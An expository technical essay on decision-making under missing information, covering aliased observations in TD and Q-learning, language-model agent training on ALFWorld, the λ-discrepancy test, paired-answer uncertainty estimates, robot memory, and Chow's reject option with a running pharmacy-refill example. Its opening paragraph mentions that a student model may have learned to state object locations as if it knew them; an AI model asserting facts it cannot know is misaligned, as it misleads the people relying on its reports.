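The last teacher usually recommended the right action, but its reasons mentioned facts that the student had no way of knowing. The student's steep fall in performance is direct evidence that an update can make an agent far worse, though it comes from a single game. Averaging alone might not explain so steep a fall. The student may also have learned to state the locations of objects as if it knew them.

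Their theory describes the same trade-off. It guarantees that the student's average performance is at least the teacher's minus a penalty, which grows with the distance between the teacher's actions and those of the best policy that lacks the hidden information. More rounds of training shrink another part of the penalty but don't reduce the part due to this distance. A better-informed teacher performs better on average, but its actions can also be further from that policy's, which increases the penalty.

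For the refill agent, the equivalent would be for a doctor who has seen the kidney results to write "ask this patient about recent blood tests" instead of "hold", but this works only if the agent can ask the patient questions.

### Value estimates that mix hidden states

Some agents learn without a teacher, by estimating how much reward to expect from each situation. Ambiguity can distort these estimates too.

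A basic method is temporal-difference learning, in the form known as TD(0). After each step, it moves its estimate for the last observation towards the reward just received plus the discount factor γ times its estimate for the next observation. When observations are ambiguous, Singh and colleagues proved, the estimates settle at the solution of

V(X) = Σ P(s | X) × (R(s) + γ × expected V of the next observation from s)

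with the sum running over the hidden states s behind observation X. P(s | X) is how often the agent is in state s when it observes X, and R(s) is the expected reward there.

The last term causes the problem. For example, an agent might enter a red room and a blue room equally often. Each room leads to its own corridor, and the two corridors look the same, but the red room's corridor ends in a reward of 2 and the blue room's ends in no reward. TD(0) gives "corridor" the average value, 1. If γ is 0.9, it then gives both rooms a value of 0.9, even though the agent can tell them apart and the red room is worth 1.8 and the blue room 0. Monte Carlo evaluation avoids this error by averaging the total rewards that actually followed each observation.

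Q-learning, a related method, estimates a value for each action after each observation, assuming that the agent will take the action with the highest estimate from then on. When an agent sees the full state, Q-learning finds the best policy however the agent explores, provided it keeps trying every action in every state. Singh and colleagues showed that this is no longer true when different hidden states produce the same observation. The learned value is then an average over those states, weighted by how often each one lies behind the observation, and the agent's way of exploring affects those weights. Two agents that explore the same surroundings differently can therefore learn different values.

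Whitehead and Ballard found that such averages can make an agent move away from a policy that was already perfect. They used the row of seven states from the previous section, where the third and sixth states look the same but moving right is always best. They started a learner on the policy of always moving right, and it stopped following that policy as it kept learning.

The formula above, with their reward of 5,000 and a discount of 0.8, shows why. If the agent passes through each state once per trip, the observation shared by the third and sixth states gets a value of about 2,690. The fifth state, which is closer to the goal than the third, gets only about 2,150. From the fourth state, going left to the third now looks better than going right to the fifth, because the sixth state raises the third's value. So the agent turns back. It then reaches the sixth state less often, and the shared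 value falls until going right looks better again. When the agent goes right, the shared value recovers and the cycle restarts. Whitehead and Ballard say the learner never settles on a stable policy.

Their solution gave the simulated robot several ways of looking at the same scene. Whenever the robot received less reward than it had expected from a view, the algorithm set that view's value to zero, so that the robot would use more reliable views instead. The algorithm required a world without randomness and at least one unambiguous view of every situation.

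Similar problems affect language-model agents. A common way to train them is to have them attempt the same task several times and reinforce the steps that seem to have led to success. A method called GraphGPO combines these attempts into a map, treats identical observations as the same place, and scores each step by the length of the shortest known route to success. *Gated-BEPO* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on ALFWorld. GraphGPO reached 92.7% success when the map included extra information to distinguish situations, such as the agent's location and what it was holding, but it barely learned when given only the raw observations.

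They explain the failure with a task that requires putting a mug in a cabinet. The text at the cabinet is the same whether or not the agent is holding the mug. Suppose the attempts include three actions from there:

- Putting the mug in the cabinet succeeds at once and scores 1.
- Leaving to fetch the mug succeeds later and scores at most 0.1, because the route is longer.
- A wrong action fails and scores 0.

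Training reinforces actions that score above the average and discourages those that score below it. The average here is at most about 0.37, so fetching the mug scores at least 0.27 below it. Training therefore discourages a step that an agent without the mug has to take.

Yan and colleagues' method also merges identical observations, but it scores each step by the average of what followed. The same three actions then get targets of 1, 0.95 and 0, which average 0.65, so fetching the mug scores 0.30 above average. In a separate test with only one training run per version, they replaced the average with the best outcome seen from each observation, and success fell from 90.4% to 65.4%. The best outcome seen from a merged observation may be available in only one of the situations behind it, so using it as the score can repeat the error in the mug example.

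The language model also received some of its recent history, so it could often determine whether it had picked up the mug. The ambiguity that mattered was in the training method's scoring. An agent can therefore have all the information it needs and still learn badly, because its training merges situations that the agent can distinguish.

### Corrections that undo one another

Developers often retrain an agent on its mistakes instead of a random sample of its cases. For example, Choudhury and Sodhi's teacher corrects only failed attempts. If the cases are ambiguous, this can make the agent switch back and forth between behaviours. The calculation below uses the invented example, not measured data.

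The refill agent begins by holding every request. Out of 1,000 requests, it wrongly holds the 900 for stable patients, so every correction is to approve. After training on these corrections, it approves everything, including the 100 requests for at-risk patients that it should hold. Every correction is now to hold, and the next update returns it to holding everything. Each update fixes the previous mistakes but creates new ones, so the penalty alternates between 9 and 20.

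Keeping the old corrections slows the cycle but doesn't end it. Suppose the agent follows the majority of all corrections so far and holds when there is a tie. One round of holding adds 900 "approve" corrections. Each round of approving adds only 100 "hold" corrections, so the agent approves for nine rounds before the totals are level, then holds for one round and starts again. Its long-run average is (9 + 9 × 20)/10 = 18.9, the same as for the policy that sampled from the label frequencies. Discarding the old corrections would have given 14.5.

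Reversals in real training can have other causes. In Choudhury and Sodhi's main experiment, success on unfamiliar tasks went from 91.0% after the first update to 83.6% after the second and 91.8% after the third. Most of the drop came from two of the six kinds of task. On tasks that involved heating something, success fell from 91.3% to 73.9% and then returned to 91.3%. Choudhury and Sodhi don't attribute the drop to ambiguity, and with only about 135 test games, chance could account for some of it.

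### When an update does help

Training on the true penalties can still work. The refill agent's expected penalty rises with the share of requests it approves, so any method that reliably lowers the penalty will lead it to hold every request, even if it began by approving them all. Q-learning would also work, because each case ends after one decision and the agent doesn't have to rely on estimates of later penalties, which could be wrong. If it tried both actions at random, it would learn that the expected penalty is 20 for approving and 9 for holding.

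Developers who have only the doctors' labels can weight each one by the loss from getting it wrong. The 100 "hold" labels then count 200 each, for a total of 20,000, and the 900 "approve" labels count 10 each, for a total of 9,000. An agent that always takes the most likely action under these weights holds every request, and its average loss per request stays at 9. An agent that picks actions at random in proportion to the weights would approve 31% of requests and average a loss of 12.4, so the weighting helps most when the agent doesn't choose at random.

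The rewards have to reflect the real consequences of each decision. If the developers gave the agent one point for every correct decision, reward training would lead it to approve everyone, just as copying the most common label does.

The source of the penalty records also matters. Suppose the agent learns from the past decisions of the pharmacist in the running example, who can call the clinic and errs 5% of the time. Nearly all the patients that the pharmacist approved were stable, so the average penalty is only about 1.2 among approved requests, compared with about 3.2 among held requests. An agent that concluded from this that approving is better would approve everyone and incur an average penalty of 20. The recorded penalties are all accurate, but the pharmacist chose between the actions using information that the agent lacks. To learn the right penalties, the agent needs cases where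 the choice didn't depend on the hidden fact, such as its own decisions. Trying out approvals on real at-risk patients would be hard to justify, so the developers might have to calculate the penalties from the labels instead.

Retraining can also bring large gains when the original errors came from too little training. Yan and colleagues tested a small language model that completed 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks with only a prompt. Training on rewards raised this to 93.2%, and raised success on WebShop, a simulated online store, from 5.2% to 74.0%. Choudhury and Sodhi's method raised a WebShop score from 29.4 to 61.8, and success on a set of command-line tasks from 60.3% to 71.8%.

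Some of these gains came in tasks with hidden facts, such as where a watch is in ALFWorld. Before training, Choudhury and Sodhi's student searched the shelves one by one until it ran out of time. Afterwards it tried the side table and then the dresser, where it found the watch. The student had learned to look in the more likely places first, even though training could not have taught it where that particular watch was.

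## Telling missing information from missing training

Some of the gains described at the end of the last section came in tasks with hidden facts, so a hidden fact alone is not a reason to stop training. Developers need to know how much of an agent's error comes from facts missing from its observation and how much from things it could still learn.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

More data of the same kind would remove an agent's epistemic uncertainty, but its aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if it had learned everything it could from its observation.

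The refill agent has both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Its uncertainty about the share of at-risk patients is epistemic, because more labelled requests reduce it. The agent's estimate of the share will typically be off by about 3 percentage points after 100 labels and by about 0.3 after 10,000. This uncertainty can affect the decision: with only 20 labels, there is a 12% chance that none of the patients is at-risk, and an agent that assumed the same was true of all patients would approve everyone. Uncertainty about whether the next patient is at-risk is aleatoric, because it would remain even if the agent knew that the share is exactly 10%.

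Whether an agent is missing information or training depends on what it receives. If developers add kidney results to the pharmacy record, the agent can tell the two groups apart once it learns what the results mean. The extra information turns aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which training can remove. Adding a memory can have the same effect.

A richer model can also seem to change which cases count as missing information and which as missing training. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (Jodogne and Piater, 2007) describes an agent that learns to act from camera images. It starts with every image in a single class, so the part that chooses actions treats all situations alike. The algorithm then looks for classes in which the pattern of rewards suggests a mixture of different situations. It splits each of these using the visual detail that best separates the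 images, and repeats this until it finds no more mixtures. If single details aren't distinctive enough, it combines several.

The images contained the deciding details, but the classes were too crude to show them. A developer who looked only at the classes would have concluded that the agent needed another sensor. The right comparison therefore uses everything the agent receives, including parts its current model ignores.

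### Why one confidence score cannot separate them

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with coins in *Experts Don't Cheat*. A model may give heads a 50% chance because it has learned that a coin is fair, or because it can't distinguish coins biased towards heads from coins biased towards tails. There is more to learn only in the second case.

The refill agent could face the same problem at two clinics. At the first, the records are identical for stable and at-risk patients. At the second, the records of at-risk patients always list one kidney drug, but the agent overlooks it. The agent gives every patient at both clinics a 10% chance of being at-risk, and 10% of them are, so its scores are calibrated, meaning they match the actual frequencies. Yet training could remove every error at the second clinic and none at the first.

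Language models add a further complication, because a question can have many good answers. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the request "Tell me about digit 5641 of π". A model might give the reply "That is 7" a low probability because it doesn't know the digit, or because it could equally well have said that the digit is odd.

The training loss has the same weakness. For the refill agent, the lowest possible cross-entropy is about 0.33, so an agent that reaches it has nothing left to learn from the record. At the second clinic the minimum is 0, so 0.33 would be a poor result. Developers usually don't know the minimum in advance. Johnson and colleagues cite a proof that data with one answer per input cannot show how close a model is to the truth, unless one makes assumptions about what the truth looks like.

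### Checking whether the error still falls

The simplest test is to train the agent on increasing amounts of data, for instance 1,000 examples, then 2,000, then 4,000, and measure its error each time on the same set of new cases. If the error is still falling, the agent needed more training. Developers should measure the average penalty as well as the accuracy, since one can improve while the other gets worse.

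A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the agent may have reached the minimum that its observation allows, or its model may be unable to use an available clue. In a small demonstration by Johnson and colleagues, two standard methods were given many examples and still became highly confident in wrong answers, because they could not fit the true pattern. A faulty training method can also flatten the curve, as it did for the agents in the last section whose training merged situations they could distinguish.

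The developers can then vary one thing at a time. If a larger model or a different training method lowers the error on the same records, the records contained information the agent wasn't using. If the error drops as soon as the developers add a particular fact, that fact was probably missing. In Heng's experiment with the shared parameter, adding one sentence took the model from chance-level scores to a perfect one without any training. For this check, the developers have to guess which fact to add.

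### Comparing two estimates of value

For agents that act over many steps, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, devised a test that requires no knowledge of the hidden states. It compares the two ways of estimating value from the last section: TD(0), which treats each observation as if it were a full state, and Monte Carlo evaluation, which does not. A setting called λ blends them, with TD(0) at λ = 0 and Monte Carlo at λ = 1. The λ-discrepancy is the distance between the estimates at two settings:

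Λ = ‖Q^λ₁ − Q^λ₂‖

Q lists the value of each action after each observation. The double bars combine all the differences into one number, such as their root mean square. To run the test, a developer keeps the policy fixed, waits for both estimates to converge and compares them.

In the last section's example of two rooms with identical-looking corridors, TD(0) values both rooms at 0.9. Monte Carlo values the red room at 1.8 and the blue room at 0, so the two methods' estimates differ by 0.9 in each room. This difference shows that "corridor" doesn't fully describe where the agent is.

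Allen and colleagues proved that the λ-discrepancy is zero for every policy when each observation comes from only one hidden state. They also proved that if any policy gives a discrepancy above zero, almost all policies do. The exceptions are policies for which the two estimates happen to agree. In their T-maze, the agent starts on a blue or red square, walks down a corridor and must then go up or down. The starting colour determines which way leads to the reward, but the agent no longer sees that colour at the junction. If rewards are not discounted, an agent that goes up exactly half the time does equally well from either colour, so the two estimates agree. With any other odds, the agent does better from one colour than the other, so the estimates differ.

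Some environments have a discrepancy of zero for every policy. In the parity-check problem, the agent sees two colours, one after the other, and then reaches a white junction. It should go up if the colours belong together (red then pink, or blue then cyan) and down otherwise. One colour alone doesn't indicate which way to go, so the expected reward after every observation is zero by either method.

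The fix is to give the agent a small memory and run the test again. Suppose a single bit records whether the first colour was red. An agent that tends to go up does better after red and pink than after red and cyan. Monte Carlo estimates reflect this difference, but TD(0) estimates don't, because both sequences lead to the same white junction with the same bit. Allen and colleagues found that almost any randomly chosen one-bit memory produced a discrepancy.

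The λ-discrepancy would also be zero for the refill agent, and memory would not help it. Each case ends after one decision, so both methods give the same values, −20 for approving and −9 for holding. Allen and colleagues explain that if the hidden states behind an observation always occur in the same proportions, the problem is equivalent to one with fully observed states and random outcomes. A nonzero discrepancy therefore shows that the past contains information the current observation lacks, but a discrepancy of zero doesn't show that the observation is good enough to avoid mistakes.

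The test can also flag harmless ambiguity. In the row of seven states from Whitehead and Ballard, moving right is always best, yet TD(0) estimates the fifth state's value at about 2,150 and Monte Carlo estimates it at 3,200. The proofs also apply to estimates that have settled. Before then, the two can differ just because one has learned faster.

### Checking what the look-alikes require

Another approach is to collect observations that look alike and check whether they require different actions. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *IntentVLA* for AliasBench, 12 simulated robot tasks they designed to be ambiguous. In one task, a robot moves a slice of bread from a plate to a skillet and later back to the plate. A picture of the robot holding the bread in mid-air doesn't show which way the bread is going.

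They took images from the ambiguous moments of each task and used a vision-language model to turn each image into a list of numbers. For each image, they found the five others with the most similar numbers. On average, 49.7% of these similar images were followed by a different step than the original image was. A second model gave 51.3%, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of one model.

Such a percentage is hard to interpret unless you know how common each next step is. If two next steps are equally common, pictures with no information about them would give about 50%. The refill agent's record has no information about a patient's kidneys, so it can't improve on a random choice, but the equivalent figure is only 18%. That is how often two randomly chosen patients belong to different groups (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

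The test assumes that the numbers preserve every detail the agent could use. If they drop a small detail, such as a single drug entry among dozens, two observations will seem identical even though the agent could learn to tell them apart. The opposite mistake is also possible, since two next steps can differ even though either would have worked. Lian and colleagues chose the moments for their ambiguity, so 49.7% does not estimate how often ordinary robot tasks are ambiguous.

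### Predicting pairs of answers

The test in *Experts Don't Cheat* requires two independent answers to each input. Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict the first answer, and then to predict the second after seeing the first. If the model already knows how likely each answer is, seeing one gives it no help with the other. If the first answer improves its prediction, the model was missing something. Its uncertainty about the true probability of an answer y to an input x is

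V(y | x) = p₁(y | x) × (p₂(y | y, x) − p₁(y | x))

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gives y as the first answer, and p₂ is the probability that it gives y as the second answer after seeing y as the first. They proved that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, V equals the average squared error in its probability for y.

For the refill agent, the result depends on where the two answers come from. Suppose that two doctors look up the same patient's kidney function and each write down a decision. After one "hold", the other is certain to be "hold" as well, so V is 0.10 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.09. Now suppose instead that the answers concern two different patients with the same record. At the first clinic, a "hold" for one patient says nothing about the other, and V is 0.10 × (0.10 − 0.10) = 0. Carrying out both versions can separate missing information from missing training:

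| What the record contains | V from two patients with the same record | V from two doctors judging the same patient |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of kidney disease | 0 | 0.09 |
| A kidney drug that the agent overlooks | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| A kidney drug that the agent notices | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the doctors know something that the record doesn't contain, so more training on the record is useless. In the second row, patients with the same record need the same decision and the agent has failed to learn it, so training should help. This use of the method goes beyond the paper's experiments. It also requires groups of patients whose records match exactly, which would be rare outside an invented example.

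Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. They compared it with several other methods, including an ensemble, which trains several models separately and treats their disagreement as a sign of gaps in what they have learned. The figures below are totals across all possible labels.

| Method | Estimated squared error, original photographs | Actual | Estimated squared error, harder version | Actual |
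|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best model trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The harder version had more classes, and the middle of each picture was scrambled. The ensemble's error almost tripled, but its estimate stayed the same. Models can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that training is complete.

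Another experiment was closer to the refill agent's situation. A model learned to cross a frozen lake by copying experts who always knew which patch of ice was unsafe. The model could see the patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, an ordinary model would copy the experts' shortcuts with no information about which were safe. Johnson and colleagues used the ratio p₁/p₂ to estimate the risk that an expert would never have taken a given path, and rejected any path with an estimated risk above 5%. With this rule, the model in their example took the shortcut when it could see the patch and went around the lake when it could not.

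The method depends on the answers being independent. If the second doctor copies the first doctor's note, their agreement will make V too high. The predictions must also be calibrated, which is hard for long text. In a test with statements about the digits of π, the ratio p₁/p₂ sometimes rose above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. For yes-or-no answers, developers can use a separate set of paired answers to correct V even if the model is badly calibrated. The correction is guaranteed only on average over many inputs, not for each one.

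### Remembering what came before

If the tests suggest that information is missing, the agent may still be able to get it without asking a person. The easiest source is often its own memory. The robot with the bread could work out where the bread is going if it remembered where it had picked the bread up.

Lian and colleagues compared several robot policies on AliasBench, all with the same training budget:

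| What the policy receives | Average success |
|---|---|
| The current camera frame only | 9.0% |
| The last four frames as well | 10.4% |
| Four frames spread over the last 16 | 28.1% |
| A memory that merges similar entries (MemoryVLA) | 14.9% |
| A compact summary of the last 16 frames (IntentVLA) | 45.8% |

The second and third rows have the same number of extra frames. At 30 frames a second, the last four frames cover just over a tenth of a second and usually miss the moment that would resolve the ambiguity. Spreading them over half a second almost triples the success rate. Lian and colleagues suggest that MemoryVLA did poorly because it averages memories that look similar, and on AliasBench these can be the memories the robot needs to keep separate.

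Longer memory can help on some tasks and hurt on others. Extending IntentVLA's window from 16 frames to 24 raised success from 31.3% to 35.9% on tasks that depend on a passing cue, such as a block that flashes briefly, but lowered it from 49.3% to 47.2% on tasks that go back and forth. In a separate set of tasks, IntentVLA raised average success from 65.3% to 72.9%, but success at putting a spoon on a towel fell from 83.0% to 70.8%. The paper's explanation is that a single frame already shows almost everything the robot needs for that task. Memory also slowed the robot's decisions from about 11.8 a second to 7.5.

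Even with IntentVLA, the robot failed more than half the AliasBench tasks. Those failures may not all come from missing information, since a robot can have the right target for a block and still drop it. On the two tasks where one arm passes an object to the other, the robot succeeded only 17% of the time.

An agent also has to learn what to remember. Allen and colleagues trained agents to reduce their λ-discrepancy while learning to earn rewards, which trains their memory to keep information that makes the two value estimates agree. This improved results in all four large environments they tested. In one, where a rover looks for valuable rocks, the ordinary agents learned to leave immediately for a small reward and never improved on that.

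More past data would not help the refill agent. Its record already includes the patient's earlier prescriptions, and it cannot learn about this patient's kidneys from other patients' cases.

### Looking again

An agent can also gather new evidence, as in the tiger problem from the first section, where it can listen before opening one of two doors. In the version by Kaelbling and colleagues, the payoffs are 10 for opening the door with the reward, −100 for opening the door with the tiger and −1 for listening. Listening correctly indicates which door hides the tiger 85% of the time.

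If the agent believes with probability b that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10b − 100(1 − b), or 110b − 100. This is positive only when b is above about 0.91. Before listening, b is 0.5, and the agent updates it by Bayes' rule after each sound. After two sounds from the left, b is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97.

| Sounds from the left, with none from the right | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
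|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 |
| 2 | 97% | 6.7 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 9.4 |

Opening the door after one sound is still a bad bet, even though the agent would probably be right, but it becomes a good bet after two matching sounds. If the sounds disagree, they cancel out and the agent is back at 50%. The best long-run plan is to listen until one side is two sounds ahead. This takes 2.7 sounds on average, so the agent earns about 4 per door after subtracting the penalty for listening.

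When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the accuracy of listening to 65%, the agent had to wait until it had heard five more sounds from one side than from the other. That takes about 15 sounds on average, and opening the door is then worth only about 5. The agent loses about 10 each time and continues only because the problem gives it no way to leave. If it could leave without penalty, it should do so without listening.

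The calculation assumes that each sound is independent evidence. If an echo made the tiger seem to be on the left every time, a second sound would add nothing to the first. Asking a patient the same question twice has a similar problem, since a patient who misremembers a kidney test will probably misremember it again. Rereading the pharmacy record is the extreme case, because it always gives the same result.

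### Finding a view that is not ambiguous

Some agents can choose what to look at, as Whitehead and Ballard's simulated robot does by moving its markers. Its task was to pick up a green block that might have others on top of it. The robot can tell how many blocks cover the green one if it looks at the green block, but not if it looks at a blue one.

The robot had to learn where to look without anyone telling it which views were ambiguous. The solution outlined in the last section, which Whitehead and Ballard called the Lion algorithm, repeats the following steps:

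1. The robot moves its attention marker four times, which gives it up to five views of the same scene.
2. It normally picks the action with the highest estimated value in any of these views, and occasionally a random one.
3. The view that gives the chosen action its highest value becomes the "lion", so called because it takes the lion's share of the credit or blame.
4. The robot acts, looks around again and works out how good its new situation is.
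5. If the result is worse than the lion's estimate, the algorithm treats the view as ambiguous and resets its value for that action to zero. Otherwise it updates the value in the usual way.

An ambiguous view's value averages over several situations, so it will eventually be too high for one of them. The algorithm then resets that value, and the agent can use a more reliable view instead. In a world without randomness, a view that identifies the situation can reach the right value and keep it, as long as the later steps also have reliable views.

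The robot practised on 1,000 random piles of four blocks. By the end, it failed on fewer than 5% of piles overall but about 10% of the hardest ones, where three blocks covered the green one. When Whitehead and Ballard added up to 20 extra blocks, some stacks became too tall for the robot's sensors to measure, and no view could identify the situation. Performance fell only slightly, mostly on the hardest piles.

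Random outcomes are a more serious problem. A single unlucky outcome makes a good view look ambiguous, and the algorithm discards its value. Whitehead and Ballard suggested tolerating small or occasional shortfalls, but had not tested this. The algorithm also has no memory, so it can't handle their example of a bus driver who hears the bell and has to remember it until the next stop.

### When only a helper is left

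Remembering, looking again and choosing among views help only if the agent can reach the deciding fact. If the fact is neither in the agent's history nor in anything it can inspect, the agent can get it only by asking someone else. What the agent can inspect depends on what the developers have connected. For example, a refill agent with access to laboratory results could look up the patient's kidney function itself.

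The agent in the running example has no such access, so it depends on the pharmacist, who can call the clinic for the patient's kidney test result. If nobody has done the test, the clinic will not have a result to give.

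## Abstaining when no action is good enough

If nobody has tested a patient's kidneys, the pharmacist may not be able to settle the case either. The refill agent then has to approve the request, hold it or decline to decide. Declining has the lowest penalty, at 4. Holding has an average penalty of 9, and approving has a higher one.

### Holding, handing over and declining

A hold is a cautious decision, but it is the wrong one for a stable patient. An agent that abstains makes no decision about the patient, while one that defers lets a helper decide.

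An agent that holds every ambiguous request and one that abstains on all of them both avoid approving dangerous refills, but holding costs more than twice as much as abstaining.

### Chow's rule

In 1957 C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation worked out when a machine should decline to decide. The machines in question read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprinted that paper and Chow's sequel of 1970. A smudged character can pass for two different ones, so the machine could reject it, which meant a second scan or a look by a person. (A look by a person is really deferral, but the derivation only needs the expected cost of a rejection, whatever follows it.)

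As before, let c(s, a) be the cost of action a in hidden state s, and count "reject" as one more action with its own cost in each state. A policy's expected cost is a sum over every observation h and every state s:

Σ P(s) × P(h | s) × c(s, action taken after h)

The action taken after one observation appears only in that observation's terms, so a designer can minimise the total by minimising each observation's share separately. By Bayes' rule, dividing the share by P(h) turns P(s) × P(h | s) into the agent's belief in s. The share then becomes Q(a | h), the expected cost of action a after h. The best policy takes whichever action has the lowest Q, and it rejects when

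min over a of Q(a | h) > r

where the minimum covers the actual rulings and r is the expected cost of rejecting.

For the refill agent, the minimum expected loss is 9 and r is 4, so it should leave the request undecided. More generally, if p is the probability that the patient is at risk, the expected loss is 200p for approving and 10(1 − p) for holding. Approving is better than abstaining when p is below 2%, and holding is better than abstaining when p is above 60%. Between those values, the agent should abstain.

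Chow's 1970 paper considers the case where all errors carry the same loss. The rule then simplifies to abstaining when the probability of the most likely answer is below 1 − t, where t is the extra loss from abstaining rather than answering correctly, divided by the extra loss from answering incorrectly rather than correctly.

Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate, without checking any answers. Suppose lowering t from 0.10 to 0.09 makes a machine reject another 100 characters. Each had a 9% to 10% chance of being misread, so the change prevents 9 or 10 errors and throws out at least 90 correct readings. Adding up such steps gives the whole error rate, provided the machine's probabilities are accurate.

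One of Chow's examples has the same kind of ambiguity as the pharmacy record. Two equally common characters produce signals that overlap, and everywhere in the overlap the first character is twice as likely as the second. All signals in the overlap are therefore equally informative. If the machine accepts all of them, it misreads 1/8 of all cases. If it rejects all of them, it makes no errors but leaves 3/8 of cases unread. It can get error and rejection rates between these extremes only by rejecting signals in the overlap at random.

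### Coverage and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named the general problem selective classification. Two quantities describe an agent that sometimes abstains. Coverage is the share of cases it decides. Selective risk is its average cost on the cases it decides:

selective risk = (expected cost from decided cases) / coverage

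With only the ambiguous record to go on, an agent that follows Chow's rule has a coverage of zero and no selective risk at all. A more varied batch shows how the quantities behave. Suppose 1,000 requests fall into three groups whose records differ (these figures are only for this calculation):

| Share at-risk | Requests | Better ruling | Expected penalty of that ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | Approve | 2 |
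| 10% | 300 | Hold | 9 |
| 70% | 100 | Hold | 3 |

The results depend on where the agent abstains:

| Abstains on | Coverage | Selective risk | Average penalty, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group | 100% | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| The 10% group | 70% | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| The 10% and 70% groups | 60% | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| The 70% group | 90% | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Every group | 0% | undefined | 4.0 |

Chow's rule picks the second row, which has the lowest average penalty. The third row has a lower selective risk, but only because selective risk excludes the patients on whom the agent abstains. A developer who reports selective risk without coverage can make an agent look better by having it abstain more often.

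Developers who can't assign a loss to abstaining can instead set a limit on selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that both goals lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's, in which the agent ranks cases by the expected loss of the best ruling, decides those below a threshold, and abstains on those above it. The agent may need to choose at random for cases exactly at the threshold. To keep selective risk at 3 in this batch, it would decide the 1% and 70% groups and a random third of the 10% group.

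### Why confidence is a poor guide

The refill agent is 90% sure that a patient with the ambiguous record is stable. Whether that is enough to act on depends on the penalty for being wrong. Chow's threshold would be 60% if every mistake had a penalty of 10, so the agent should act, but 98% if every mistake had a penalty of 200, so it should abstain. In the real example, one kind of mistake has a penalty of 10 and the other 200, so each action needs its own threshold. The agent needs 98% confidence that a patient is stable before approving, but only 60% confidence that a patient is at-risk before holding.

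The fourth row of the last table comes from an agent that uses confidence anyway. It abstains in the group where it is least sure of the more likely state (70%, compared with 99% and 90% in the other two). This leaves it worse off than if it had never abstained, because a hold in that group would probably be right and would do little harm if it were wrong.

Chow's rule also needs good probabilities, though not perfect ones. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. But an error that crosses the threshold changes the decision. If a refill agent estimated the at-risk share at 1% when it was 10%, it would expect approval to cost 2 and would approve everyone, at an actual cost of 20. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that when the estimated probabilities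 contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off, and that separate thresholds for each class did better on remote-sensing images from several sensors. The costs can be just as hard to estimate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the usual methods rely on cost information that people seldom have.

### When declining does harm

The penalty of 4 assumes that a patient without a ruling has somewhere else to go. Suppose there is no other clinic nearby, and a stable patient loses several days looking for one before running out of tablets. If the penalty for abstaining is 12 for a stable patient and stays at 4 for an at-risk patient, it averages 11.2, and the agent should go back to holding. Chow's 1957 version allows for this because the penalty for abstaining can differ from state to state. Many later versions use one fixed penalty,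 which hides this difference.

The derivation also treats every case as separate. If the agent abstains on a patient this month, the patient may come back next month in worse health, and the penalty for abstaining should include that risk. Some settings have no neutral option. A self-driving car at speed has to keep steering, and stopping in its lane is an action with its own risks.

### Learners that say "I don't know"

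Chow's rule is for an agent that already has its probabilities. An agent that is still learning has a second reason to abstain, since its estimates may be wrong. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a kind of learner for this situation, usually called KWIK. For each input, the learner must either make a prediction or say "I don't know", in which case it gets to see the answer. All its predictions must be accurate, except with a small probability that the designer sets, and it can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

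The simplest such learner works by elimination. Suppose one of 20 drugs always marks an at-risk patient, and the agent has to find out which. It starts with 20 candidate rules and answers only when all the remaining candidates agree about a record. Otherwise it says "I don't know", learns the patient's true state and discards every candidate that was wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one candidate, so there can be at most 19 of them, and the agent never makes a mistake.

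This works only if one of the candidates is correct. *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning* calls this requirement a major limitation of the standard framework and relaxes it by allowing some error in the learner's model.

From the ambiguous record, a KWIK learner can predict only a probability. It outputs "I don't know" until it has seen enough patients to estimate that probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 are enough for an estimate within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. After that, it outputs "10%" every time, even though the fact about the patient's kidneys is still missing. "I don't know" therefore signals missing training. An agent that should also abstain when information is missing needs Chow's rule as well, under which it would abstain here at any share between 5% and 15%.

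### Learning without seeing the answers

A KWIK learner finds out the answer whenever it holds back. Often nobody supplies one. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied an agent with no such feedback and no mentor to consult. In each round it sees an input and chooses between two actions:

- Abstain, which always earns 0 and teaches it nothing.
- Commit, which means following an existing policy. This earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

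The existing policy does well on the most familiar input, and the distance from that input measures how unfamiliar a new one is. Rewards change by at most L per unit of distance. The agent's regret is the total reward it loses by not always making the better choice. The aim is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

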